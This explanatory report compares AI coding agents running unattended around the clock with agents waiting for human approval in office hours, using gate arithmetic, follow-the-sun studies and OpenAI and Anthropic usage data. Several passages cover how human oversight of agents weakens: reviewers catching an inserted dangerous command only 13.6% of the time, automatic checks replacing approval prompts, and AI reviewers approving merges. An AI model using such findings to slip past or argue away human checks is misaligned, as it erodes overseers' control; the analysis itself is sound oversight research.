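# Running AI agents day and night compared with stopping for human approval in working hours

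## What a working-hours gate costs: the arithmetic of the week

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the last. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it finishes or something stops it, often a rule that a person must approve the next step. Agents can run at any hour, but the people who approve their work mostly keep office hours, so agents lose running time waiting for approval. How much output is lost depends on how often and at what time of day the agent has to stop, and on how much work people could have checked even if it had kept running.

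Suppose a developer starts a coding agent on a long task on a Friday afternoon, and at 17:05 it reaches a command it needs approval to run. The reviewer went home at 17:00 and comes back at 9:00 on Monday. The agent sits idle for 63 hours and 55 minutes, waiting for a decision that may take ten seconds.

An approval request is a *gate*, a point where an agent must stop until a person approves its work or its next step. Under *working-hours gating*, the people who can open gates are available only during office hours. If those hours are 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday, nobody can open a gate for 128 of the week's 168 hours. Under *unattended operation*, the agent keeps working through nights and weekends with nobody watching or approving.

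Products vary widely in how often they stop for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally requested approval for every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine with limits on files and network access. The *Sandbox* page of the Codex documentation lists three common approval policies: Codex can stop before any command outside a trusted set, stop only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never stop.

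There is usually another gate at the end of the job. Coding agents tend to deliver their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code that someone reviews before merging it. Where a project on the code-hosting site GitHub requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked GitHub's Copilot agent for the change does not count, so a second person has to review it. The automated tests on Copilot's pull requests also used to wait for a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets project administrators remove that step.

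Agents can work unattended even when a person must approve their work before it merges. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer that starts a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight code projects. The sessions repair failing tests, build features that Holloran requested the night before, and open pull requests. They need no approval along the way, but Holloran reviews all the work before it merges.

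### How many hours the agent gains

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time reviewer works 40 of them. An agent that never stops can run for at most 168/40 = 4.2 times as many hours as one that runs only while the reviewer is at work. In *The 168 hour week*, the blogger 0x4d44 took this comparison as a reason to try to keep a group of coding agents busy around the clock.

Few gated agents lose that much, because an agent with a fresh approval keeps working after the reviewer has left, up to the next gate. The loss depends on the *gate spacing*, the hours of agent work between gates. The table below shows the effect of gate spacing on a single chain of work, in which every step needs the one before it and the agent has nothing else to do while it waits. The figures assume that the reviewer approves instantly, up to and including 17:00, and that the agent works at a steady speed, makes no errors,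 has all the computing power it needs and never runs out of work.

| Gate spacing | Agent hours per week | Gain from removing the gates | Agent hours if the evening gate comes just after 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | about 40 | 4.2 times | about 40 |
| 1 hour | 45 | 3.7 times | about 40 |
| 4 hours | 60 | 2.8 times | about 40 |
| 8 hours | 80 | 2.1 times | about 40 |
| 24 hours | 120 | 1.4 times | 120 (no evening gate) |

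In the 8-hour row, the agent starts at 9:00 on Monday and reaches its first gate at 17:00, when the reviewer approves the next stretch. The agent works until 1:00 on Tuesday, then waits 8 hours for the office to open. The same pattern repeats on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. After Friday's approval, the agent works until 1:00 on Saturday, then waits 56 hours until Monday morning. The five 16-hour runs give 80 hours of work a week.

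These totals depend on the approval at 17:00. If each stretch takes 8 hours and 5 minutes, the agent reaches its gate at 17:05 each working day, after the reviewer has left, and waits until the next working morning. It then works 40.4 hours a week instead of 80. The last column shows the effect of just missing the reviewer at the other spacings, so the second column is a best case. Real stretches of work vary in length, so a real agent would reach the gate in time on some evenings and miss the reviewer on others, and its weekly total would fall between the two columns. Gates 24 hours apart avoid the problem because they come up in the morning.

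The last approval of the day therefore matters far more than the others. A reviewer who can approve 16 hours of work at 17:00 from Monday to Thursday, and 64 hours of work on Friday, loses no agent hours and still sees the work at least once every working day. However, an agent may not use a 64-hour stretch well, because an early error can spoil everything built on it.

Night hours look most valuable under the assumption that the work is a single chain of tasks. If the tasks are independent, an agent waiting for approval on one can move on to the next, and a company that needs more agent hours can start more agents. Five agents running only in office hours supply 200 agent hours a week, more than one agent running nonstop. Night work is then useful mainly because it uses computers that would otherwise be idle. In a chain, extra agents don't help, so the only hours left to add are at night.

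The assumption of steady speed also hides how much time agents spend waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, with another agent as the reviewer. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. The rest went to test runs, builds, checks on a simulated phone, other commands and idle time. Slow tests delay agents during the day too, so the ratio of 4.2 still holds, but an agent hour contains much less than an hour of model work. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. If the two runs were of similar length, that is roughly the gain the table gives for removing an 8-hour gate.

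The gates that delay agents for the most hours also seem to be the ones where people reject the least. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Plans come up rarely, while permission prompts can come up every few minutes. In August 2026 Anthropic therefore began to make "auto mode" the default for most subscription plans. In this mode, an automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones without a person present. OpenAI offers a similar automatic review for requests that would otherwise wait for someone. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions of all kinds had already fallen from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

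Removing approval gates that come up every few minutes could, in theory, give an agent up to 4.2 times the working hours. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which is a much smaller gain. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of those users presumably still close their laptops at night, and keen users may have switched to auto mode first.

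### How long a gate waits

The gate times in the table follow from the reviewer's arrival at 9:00, but some gates can come up at any hour. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. On an unattended run, that could happen at 3:00 on a Sunday.

The mean wait for a gate at a random moment of the week can be worked out from the hours the office is closed. It closes for 16 hours on each night from Monday to Thursday and for 64 hours over the weekend. A gate that falls at random inside one of these gaps waits, on average, half the gap's length, which is 8 hours overnight or 32 hours over the weekend.

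- With probability 40/168 the gate comes up in office hours and waits for nothing.
- With probability 64/168 it falls in one of the four weeknights and waits 8 hours on average.
- With probability 64/168 it falls in the weekend and waits 32 hours on average.

The mean wait is therefore (64 × 8 + 64 × 32)/168, or about 15.2 hours. For requests made outside office hours, the mean is 20 hours. The weekend accounts for four fifths of all the waiting, although it has only as many closed hours as the four weeknights combined. Reviewing requests once at 17:00 on Saturday would split the 64-hour weekend gap into 24 and 40 hours and reduce the overall mean to 9.5 hours. Reviewers working in shifts could remove most of the remaining wait.

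These waits still assume that a reviewer in the office answers at once. *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts the usual delay between a pull request and useful feedback at more than 24 hours, sometimes days. An agent with 8-hour gates and a full day's wait at each one works at most 8 hours in every 32, or 42 hours a week. Removing the gates would give it 4 times the hours, compared with 2.1 times in the table. With gates every few minutes, the gain would go far above the ceiling of 4.2 times, which assumes a reviewer who answers promptly during working hours. Waiting for a slow reviewer takes more of the agent's time than the nights do.

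Anthropic's data on its own offices doesn't show whether agents wait mainly because reviewers are slow or because they are off work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports the study's finding that waiting for a human took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. If an agent needed approval every few minutes and its reviewer answered instantly throughout a 40-hour week, the agent would still wait 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%. A share near 80% could therefore arise without slow reviewers, but delays during working hours, such as a session waiting through a long meeting, could also contribute to it.

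### How much work the reviewers can pass

Running agents for more hours does not necessarily produce more finished work. *Throughput* is the amount of accepted, usable work finished per week, and *calendar time* is the time from the start of a piece of work to its finish, including waiting. *Review capacity*, the amount of agent output that the available people can check per week, is why running agents at night can improve one without changing the other.

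If every item needs r hours of review, a reviewer who works 40 hours a week can pass at most 40/r items in that time, however long the agents run. That is 80 items at half an hour each, or 20 at two hours each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the oversight of AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the general condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the review time for each, and C is the reviewers' available time.

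An agent that needs 4 hours per item finishes 10 items in a 40-hour office week. If each item takes 1 hour to review, the reviewer is idle for 30 hours. Running day and night, the agent finishes 42 items and the reviewer can pass 40 of them, so throughput rises almost as much as the agent's output. With four agents, the items finished in office hours already fill the same reviewer's week. If the four also run at night and on weekends, they finish 168 items, but the reviewer still passes only 40, and the backlog grows by 128 items every week. Night hours raise throughput only if the agents' daytime output is below 40/r, the number of items the reviewer can pass in a week when each takes r hours to review.

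Running unattended can still get an urgent item finished sooner. Suppose the item needs 24 hours of agent work and an hour of review, and work starts at 9:00 on Monday. An agent that needs approval every few minutes can work only during office hours, so it finishes at 17:00 on Wednesday and the reviewer approves the item by 10:00 on Thursday. An unattended agent finishes at 9:00 on Tuesday, and the item can be approved by 10:00 that morning, two days earlier. If the reviewer's week was already full, though, that hour of review is taken from another item, and the total amount of work reviewed that week stays the same.

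Delays build up well before reviewers reach their limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose attention is the scarce resource and to which work arrives at random. In its formula, the average wait before review is the average time per item multiplied by a term for how much that time varies and by ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. If every review takes exactly an hour, an item waits an average of 2 working hours at 80% of capacity and 9.5 at 95%, which is more than a full office day. At 100%, waits grow without limit. A night's output reaches the reviewer all at once at 9:00, which is less favourable than the random arrivals in the basic model.

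Bartolucci and Vivo also count the human time spent repairing errors missed in review, and that time belongs in r. If an item takes an hour to review and one in ten later needs five hours of repair, r is 1.5 hours and the cap drops from 40 items a week to about 27. Repeated rounds of review also raise r. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot each take several human reviews.

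In some jobs, people already can't read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read one week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would finish about 9% of it. Much of that text is surely not worth reading, and a reviewer needs the result more than the agent's running commentary, so 424 hours is not an estimate of r. But it does suggest that engineers' agents began producing more than a person could read some time ago, even without additional overnight runs.

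Spending less time on each item lowers r and raises the cap, but it also makes the checking worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less, grant more, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers under pressure rationally let more drafts through unread. Anthropic saw something similar when it inserted one plainly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

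A result like that strengthens the case for taking people out of some reviews. *The End of Code Review* goes furthest, arguing that agents can now replace human inspection of code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) accepts that a person reading every line "caps agentic throughput at human review capacity", but asks what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. It proposes matching the review to the risk and keeping the heaviest checks for the changes that could do most harm. Since September 2026, GitHub has let projects count an AI reviewer's approval towards merging, though the setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). With the four agents, the single reviewer and an hour's review per item, 128 of the 168 weekly items, or 76%, would have to go through without a person checking them before all the night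 work counted as throughput.

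## Follow-the-sun software development: round-the-clock work by people

Long before they had agents, software companies tried to use the night hours by passing work between people in different time zones. In *follow-the-sun development*, a team works its normal day, then gives its unfinished work to a team further west, where the day is just starting. Passing unfinished work from one worker, team or agent to another is called a *handoff*. In one project at the Indian software company Infosys, each day's work went from Melbourne to Bangalore, then to Monterrey in Mexico, and returned to Melbourne the next morning.

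Kroll (2014) writes in *A Software Process Model for Follow the Sun Development* that the method's only advantage is finishing a project sooner, and that it suits clients who need a product quickly and don't mind what it costs. An agent that runs at night also adds working hours to the day, so the results of these human teams give some idea of how much of the theoretical gain is achieved in practice.

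In follow-the-sun development, all the sites work on the same phase of one project, and each depends on what the last one left behind. *Empirical Evidence in Follow the Sun Software Development* (Kroll, Richardson and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the research, uses this dependence to distinguish it from 24-hour support, with which it is easily confused. *The Use of Information Systems in Collocated and Distributed Teams* (Seshasai, Malter and Gupta, 2007) describes how a company with call centres in three or four time zones can send each call to a centre where it is daytime. Each call is a separate piece of work, and whoever answers it needs little from the previous shift.

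### The savings on paper

Suppose a project is a single chain of tasks that needs 240 hours of work. One site working 8 hours a day finishes it in 30 working days. Two sites whose working hours don't overlap work 16 hours a day between them and finish in 15 days, which saves 50% of the time. Three sites cover all 24 hours and finish in 10 days, which saves 67%. With n sites, up to three, the fraction of time saved is 1 − 1/n.

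Three sites with ordinary working weeks supply 120 hours a week, 3 times what one office supplies. An agent that never stops also works through the weekend, so it supplies the maximum of 168 hours, which is 4.2 times what one office supplies and reduces elapsed time by 76%.

These figures assume that handoffs take no time and that each team starts at full speed. If every site loses h hours of its 8-hour day to handoffs, n sites do n(8 − h) hours of useful work a day, and the saving is 1 − 8/(n(8 − h)). Losing one hour per site reduces the saving from 50% to 43% with two sites and from 67% to 62% with three. The saving disappears when two sites each lose 4 hours a day, or three sites each lose 5 hours and 20 minutes.

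The formula also compares one team with two or three teams of the same size. That's fair for a chain of tasks, because extra people in one office wouldn't help. But a company might instead split a team of 12, who could all work in parallel, into three groups of four. They would supply the same working hours per day as before, so the 67% figure would no longer apply.

Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky (2010), in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development*, set out 12 propositions about when the method can work. They put the most weight on efficient handoffs. Splitting a project between sites adds coordination between them, but it can also reduce coordination within each site and let individuals get more done. The project gets shorter only if the gains within the sites outweigh the added coordination between them. They also consider factors such as how well the schedule uses the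 24-hour day, the development method and the structure of the product.

### What teams gained in practice

The measured gains are much smaller than 50%. In *Follow the sun software development*, Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa (2009) compared the speed of follow-the-sun teams with that of teams in one place. They call this the first quasi-experiment on the method, meaning a comparison without the full controls of an experiment. The follow-the-sun teams finished about 10% sooner, according to *Researching into Follow-the-Sun Software Development* (Kroll, Hess and colleagues, 2011), and the experimenters thought a larger gain was possible. A single team would save the same 10% by working 8.9 hours a day instead of 8, although in theory two sites provide 16 working hours a day and three provide 24.

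In a field experiment, Seshasai and colleagues followed two software teams on similar tasks, one in a single location and the other spread around the world, and found that they performed equally well overall. The researchers found this encouraging, since managers often expect distance to hurt a team. But the only purpose of follow-the-sun development is speed, so merely matching a single-location team is a poor result. With one team of each kind, it's also hard to separate the effect of location from the effect of the people. Gupta, Seshasai and two others published a related comparison in 2009.

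Adding sites seems to raise speed. Van Solingen and Valkema varied the number of sites in a controlled experiment in 2010, and Kroll reports that average working speed rose as they added sites to the daily cycle. The effect on accuracy was harder to measure. Kroll and colleagues report that in a simulation by Setamanit, Wakeland and Raffo, two sites with no overlap in working hours took 50% longer than a single site, while three sites with some overlap took 11% less time. The modellers attributed the two-site delay to communication problems at the handoffs. Because a simulation's results depend on its builders' assumptions, these figures are better evidence of how much handoffs matter than of how long real projects take.

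More overlap in working hours may not always be better. Espinosa, Nan and Carmel had 42 pairs of students simulate a follow-the-sun project in 2007. As Kroll describes it, the pairs worked faster when their hours overlapped fully or not at all than when they overlapped in part. *Temporal Distance, Communication Patterns, and Task Performance in Teams* (Espinosa, Nan and Carmel, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment with four degrees of time separation, in which communication accounted for much of the link between time separation and performance. Passing on information was associated with faster work, and agreeing on what it meant with more accurate work. A team could therefore hand over plenty of information at the end of a shift and keep up its speed, but still build the wrong thing.

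The most detailed record of a real project comes from Infosys, where Kroll, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2013) studied whether the method was feasible. Melbourne, Bangalore and Monterrey each had two developers, and the company planned to build an application in two sprints, or blocks of work, of two weeks each. It took 5.5 weeks instead of 4. Kroll's thesis has the figures for the two sprints:

| | Sprint 1 | Sprint 2 |
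|---|---|---|
| Planned hours | 368 | 464 |
| Hours worked | 432.5 | 350 |
| Share of planned tasks completed | 68% | 62% |

If the tasks were of similar size, the team worked at about 58% of the planned speed per hour in the first sprint and 82% in the second, so it seems to have learned quickly. The late finish is weak evidence against the method. New document templates caused rework that added an estimated 50% to the work. Training and holidays also took people away, and some developers left for other projects. A smaller group completed the remaining tasks in the usual way in the last week and a half. There was also no comparable single-site team to measure against, only the company's own estimate.

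Kroll's figures help to show how much time a handoff takes. The company's phone system logged 25 handoff calls in the first sprint. They lasted 38 minutes on average, against a planned 30, and ranged from 11 minutes to 69. If both developers at each end took part, the calls took about 63 hours of their time, or 15% of all the hours the team worked in that sprint. A site with one call at the start of the day and another at the end would lose 76 minutes. Putting that loss into the formula reduces the three-site saving from 67% to 60%. The time spent on calls is therefore far too small to explain why teams gain 10% or nothing. Most of the loss must come from other causes, such as misunderstood work, rework and waiting for answers.

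Two IBM case studies by Treinen and Miller-Frost (2006) fit that explanation. In the successful case, IBM merged groups in the United States and Australia into one close team. The other case covered three failed projects in the United States and India. According to Kroll and colleagues, the designers had never worked with the Indian team, which misread their specifications because these relied on unstated assumptions. Under time pressure, the American developers often redid the work themselves. The sites also had different development set-ups, and cost estimates and cultural differences caused problems.

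Several companies gave up on follow-the-sun development. In IBM's first documented attempt, in 1997, five teams in five countries found the daily handoffs too hard to coordinate. IBM kept the five sites but stopped passing work around the clock. Experts at Intel considered the method unfeasible and never used it. *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software* lists IBM and Infosys among the many companies that tried the method and abandoned it, but accounts of Infosys differ. According to one, the company used the method for days or months at a time in 2005, while in another its managers say it had never run such a project.

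The 2018 mapping study by Kroll and colleagues shows how thin the evidence is. They searched seven digital libraries for work published from 1990 to May 2017 and reduced 2,406 results to 57 papers on 32 studies. They classed only 5 of the papers as evaluation research, meaning that someone had put a technique into practice and evaluated it. They too report that many companies tried the method and abandoned it, but they take this from the 2010 article by Carmel and colleagues. They don't count the attempts, and nobody seems to know what share of projects failed.

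The mapping study lists four conditions that a follow-the-sun project must meet: at least two sites in different time zones, high dependence between them, the aim of shortening the project, and success in shortening it. The last condition is a problem because it excludes failed attempts, so anyone who applied the definition strictly would find that the method always works.

Some teams report success. In 2002, Ramesh and Dennis described a project in the United States and India that finished in the estimated time, although its developers didn't always document their changes. In a report published by the Agile Alliance, a technical lead on IBM's Watson Discovery described a team that drew on earlier advice about daily handoffs, shared tools and meeting in person first. The team outgrew its original goals and expanded to five teams around the world. People are more likely to write up a project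 like that than one they dropped, but it shows that the problems don't always make a project fail.

### Why work across sites takes longer

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) provides the best data on delay, though it covers ordinary distributed work, in which sites cooperated without handing over all their work each evening. It examined two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent, one with sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other with sites in the United States and Ireland. The study used two years of records of requests to change the software, 2,227 in the first department and 4,974 in the second, and measured the number of days between the first and last code changes for each request.

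In the first department, a request took about 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were at two or more. In the second, the figures were about 7 and 18 days. Distributed requests took about 2.5 times as long in both departments, which built different kinds of software and shared no staff.

Herbsleb and Mockus found that the number of people involved explained the difference in time. Distributed requests involved more people, and requests with more people took longer. Neither the size of a request, measured by the number of code changes, nor its spread, measured by the number of modules affected, explained the difference. Once the analysis accounted for the number of people and the other factors, working across sites had no significant effect of its own. The pattern remained when they left out requests that only one person had worked on.

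The researchers suggest several reasons why work across sites involves more people. A developer who can't find the right expert at another site may recruit two others who each know part of the answer. An expert down the hall can explain a fix in a few minutes, while a distant one may have to make the change personally. Poor communication also leads to conflicting or incomplete changes that others have to repair. The researchers call these explanations speculative, and they can't rule out from their data that some requests needed more people because they were harder in ways that size and spread don't capture.

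A survey in the first department also points to slow answers. Developers reported being delayed about as often waiting for someone at another site (1.9 times a month) as for someone at their own (2.1 times). But the delays averaged 2.4 days when the other person was at a distant site and 0.9 days when they were local. Time zones can't be the whole reason, since Britain and Germany are only an hour apart. The researchers note that people whose offices are 30 metres apart communicate about as rarely as people separated by oceans.

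Better handoffs can recover some of the loss. *FTSProc* (Hess and Audy, 2012) tested a procedure for handing off work in writing, without live conversation. Before the work starts, someone writes automated tests for each requirement. At the end of a shift, each developer uploads the latest code and fills in a form on what they did, how the work should continue, what is blocking it and which tests now pass. The next team reads the forms and the list of failing tests before planning its day.

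The experiment had two teams of four people. Each team simulated two sites and built the same simple mathematical program, with 12 requirements, in up to four 20-minute shifts. The team with the procedure completed all 12 requirements correctly, and its last shift took only 7 minutes. The other team used all four shifts and completed 4 requirements correctly and 8 in part. With only one small team using each approach, the difference could be due to the developers' skill, and the program was much simpler than real software. Still, tests and a short written record take little effort, and they would be just as useful to someone taking over from an agent.

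### What carries over to an agent working at night

An agent that works through the night avoids the handoff between sites. It doesn't have to work out what a colleague did eight hours earlier, and it adds no people to the job, so the 2.5-times delay shouldn't be applied to it as a standard penalty for night work. Each working day still has two handoffs, one in the evening when a person gives the agent its instructions and one in the morning when a reviewer takes over its work.

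Handing work to an agent in the evening carries the same risk that led IBM's projects in India to fail. If the agent misreads an assumption behind its instructions, nobody is there to correct it. In a three-site team, another group of people looks at the work after about 8 hours and may notice the mistake. An agent can continue with the mistake for 16 hours on a weeknight and 64 hours over a weekend.

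The Infosys teams also had trouble with weekends. On the first weekend they handed over by email, and the people who received the work struggled to understand the new tasks and how to continue. The second weekend went better because the teams had discussed the tasks in the Friday calls. Similarly, someone leaving an agent to work until Monday could start it early enough on Friday to answer its questions and look at its first results.

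In the morning, the reviewer receives up to 16 hours of work that they haven't seen. The Infosys developers spent a lot of time trying to understand the code and find the latest changes, even though they could talk to the people who had made them. Their calls lasted 38 minutes on average. If a reviewer needs that long to catch up each morning, five mornings take 3.2 hours, or 8% of a 40-hour week. The reviewer may need much longer, because an agent can produce far more in a night than two developers in a day.

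Even a slow morning handoff takes little of the agent's time. If the agent stops for an hour while the reviewer catches up, it still works 23 hours of a weekday, compared with 8 if it can work only in office hours. Bad nights waste more time. If the reviewer also has to throw away one night's work in three, the agent averages about 17.7 useful hours a day, or 2.2 times the office-hours total. This excludes the time the reviewer spends discovering that the work is bad.

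### The cost of reviewers in shifts

A company could also keep requiring human approval and pay people to review at night. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each of them misses 7 weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, the number rises to 4.9. If reviewers also overlap for 38 minutes at each of the week's 21 handoffs between eight-hour shifts, it rises to about 5.2.

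A cheaper option is to have one reviewer at each of three sites eight hours apart, so that all three could work in the daytime. Seshasai and colleagues note that people can work at night for a while, but that it isn't a good long-term arrangement. Only 48 hours at the weekend would remain uncovered. The table compares the options without accounting for leave or handoffs, and assumes that a gate comes up at a random moment of the week and that reviewers on duty answer at once.

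| Review cover | Full-time reviewers | Hours covered per week | Mean wait at a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, office hours | 1 | 40 | 15.2 hours |
| Three sites, office hours | 3 | 120 | 6.9 hours |
| Shifts at all hours | 4.2 | 168 | none |

Whether this is worth paying for depends on how often the agents stop. If they stop for approval every few minutes, each agent needs a reviewer's constant attention. Working in shifts, 4.2 reviewers could keep one agent running nonstop, but they could get as many agent hours by each supervising an agent in office hours, without night work or handoffs. Shifts therefore make sense only for a single chain of work that the company badly needs sooner.

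With less frequent gates, a night reviewer has very little to do for any one agent. An agent that runs nonstop with gates every 8 hours makes 21 requests a week, and about 16 of them come outside office hours if they fall at random times. If each review takes half an hour, those requests fill 8 of the 128 hours a week that the company has to pay someone to cover. Filling all 128 hours would take 16 such agents, or somewhat fewer if the company wants to avoid queues.

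Adding reviewers also raises review capacity, but they need to work at night only for decisions that stop the agent. In the earlier example of four nonstop agents and one overloaded reviewer, 4.2 reviewers would have just enough time to check everything, and they could do it during the day if the agents could continue without them.

How hard it is for one reviewer to hand over to another depends on what they have to decide. A request to run a single command is much like a call to a support centre, since the next reviewer can usually judge it without knowing the whole history. Approving the next stage of a week-long project is closer to follow-the-sun development. Three to five people would share responsibility for one piece of work, and each would have to understand what the agent had done and why the previous reviewer had let it continue. If they didn't, the company would be paying for overnight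 reviews that provided little check on the agent.

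## How much agents run outside working hours: usage records from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published records of how long people run their coding agents. Most people's agents run for too few hours to fill the working day, let alone the night. A small group runs many agents at once, for long enough that some of the work probably happens while the users sleep.

### Running time at OpenAI

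Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long Codex ran each day for OpenAI staff, for people on company accounts and for people on personal accounts. They added up the length of every *turn*, the stretch of work an agent does after one instruction from the user. They counted pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time, since the agent may be waiting for a command to finish, but excluded longer pauses, which usually mean the agent is waiting for a person. Three agents running at the same time for an hour count as three hours.

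Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on Thursday, June 11, 2026, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. An employee who did the same every working day would use 12.5 hours a week, well short of the 40 available even if agents stopped for human approval every few minutes. Running agents at night therefore wouldn't help this employee unless there was more work for the agents to do.

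OpenAI's heaviest internal users, at the 99th percentile, ran about 71 hours of agent turns a day, nearly 88% more than on April 7, when the figure must have been about 38. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that these users regularly run more than 60 hours a day, spread over parallel agents. The daily total can't show how much of the work happened at night, because three agents running nonstop would produce about 71 hours, and so would nine running only in office hours. Nine at once is plausible, since 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point in the week before June 11.

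Agents ran for much less time outside OpenAI, where the median user ran them only occasionally. About two thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once that week, compared with 10.7% at OpenAI. Among the heaviest outside users (the 99th percentile), running time grew by roughly 25% on company accounts and 50% on personal ones.

The method probably misses much of the night work. Johnston and colleagues leave out non-interactive turns, such as those in batch scripts. A job that a timer starts at 2:00, like some of Holloran's scheduled sessions, would probably not count, and neither would the two hours an agent spends waiting for a long test run. But an agent that waits 25 minutes for someone to approve a command counts as running the whole time.

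OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The August level is equivalent to one agent per researcher running around the clock on working days, or about three running at once during office hours.

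The heaviest users probably raise that average a lot. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use. At the median rate, another company would pay about $150,000 a year for each researcher, assuming 250 working days. Cost alone could keep other companies from running agents that much.

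### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions with Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and early January, then fell slightly. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from their holidays, perhaps to more narrowly defined tasks.

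Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a similar pattern in the company's own Claude Code data, which extend to late April 2026. Jellyfish sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The median run lasted 1 minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a much longer run, which lasted about 25 hours without interruption. The table shows how far into the night a run of each length would last if it started when the reviewer left.

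| Run | Length | Finish, if started at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn, Anthropic | 45 seconds | 17:01 |
| 99.9th percentile, Anthropic | 45 minutes | 17:45 |
| 99.9th percentile, Jellyfish | 94 minutes | 18:34 |
| Single long Codex run | 25 hours | 18:00 the next day |

These percentiles are based on turns rather than hours, so they understate the importance of long runs. A ten-hour turn takes as much agent time as 800 turns of 45 seconds, but counts as only one turn. Long runs could be very rare and still make up a large share of agents' total working hours.

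Agents spend some of that time waiting. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and builds. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Long turns also did no better than short ones per minute of running time. Jellyfish concludes that long runs are more productive because the longest 0.1% of turns led to 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%, but those long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, compared with less than 8 for the shortest 90%.

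Anthropic also found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step. Anthropic has since reported that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

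Supervising an agent by interrupting it works only while somebody is watching. Users most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Agents also stop of their own accord, and Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
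- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or other access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

The last three reasons account for 36% of these stops, and a user could prevent many of them by writing a clearer request and granting access and permission the evening before. Choices between approaches are harder to anticipate. The user could tell the agent to pick one and record why, but might find in the morning that it had spent the night on the wrong one. Claude also asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it is most likely to stop on the kind of task that would take all night.

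### Nights and weekends

In June 2026, Anthropic published hourly and daily patterns of Claude use in a chapter called "Cadences". Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and the rest are for work and study. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Claude Code shows a similar pattern, with less personal use throughout. At weekends, people use Claude Code less for designing the server side of software and for data storage, and more for games, financial trading and designing AI agents. That looks more like people starting their own projects than office work continuing without them.

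Tasks from better-paid occupations make up a larger share of the work people do at night and at weekends than in working hours, while lower-paid work, such as telemarketing and clerical tasks, makes up a smaller share. The pattern remained when Anthropic left out computing and mathematical jobs. Anthropic can't identify users' jobs, but suggests that people in better-paid occupations may be more likely to work outside normal hours. If so, someone is at the keyboard during much of this night use, ready to answer the agent's questions.

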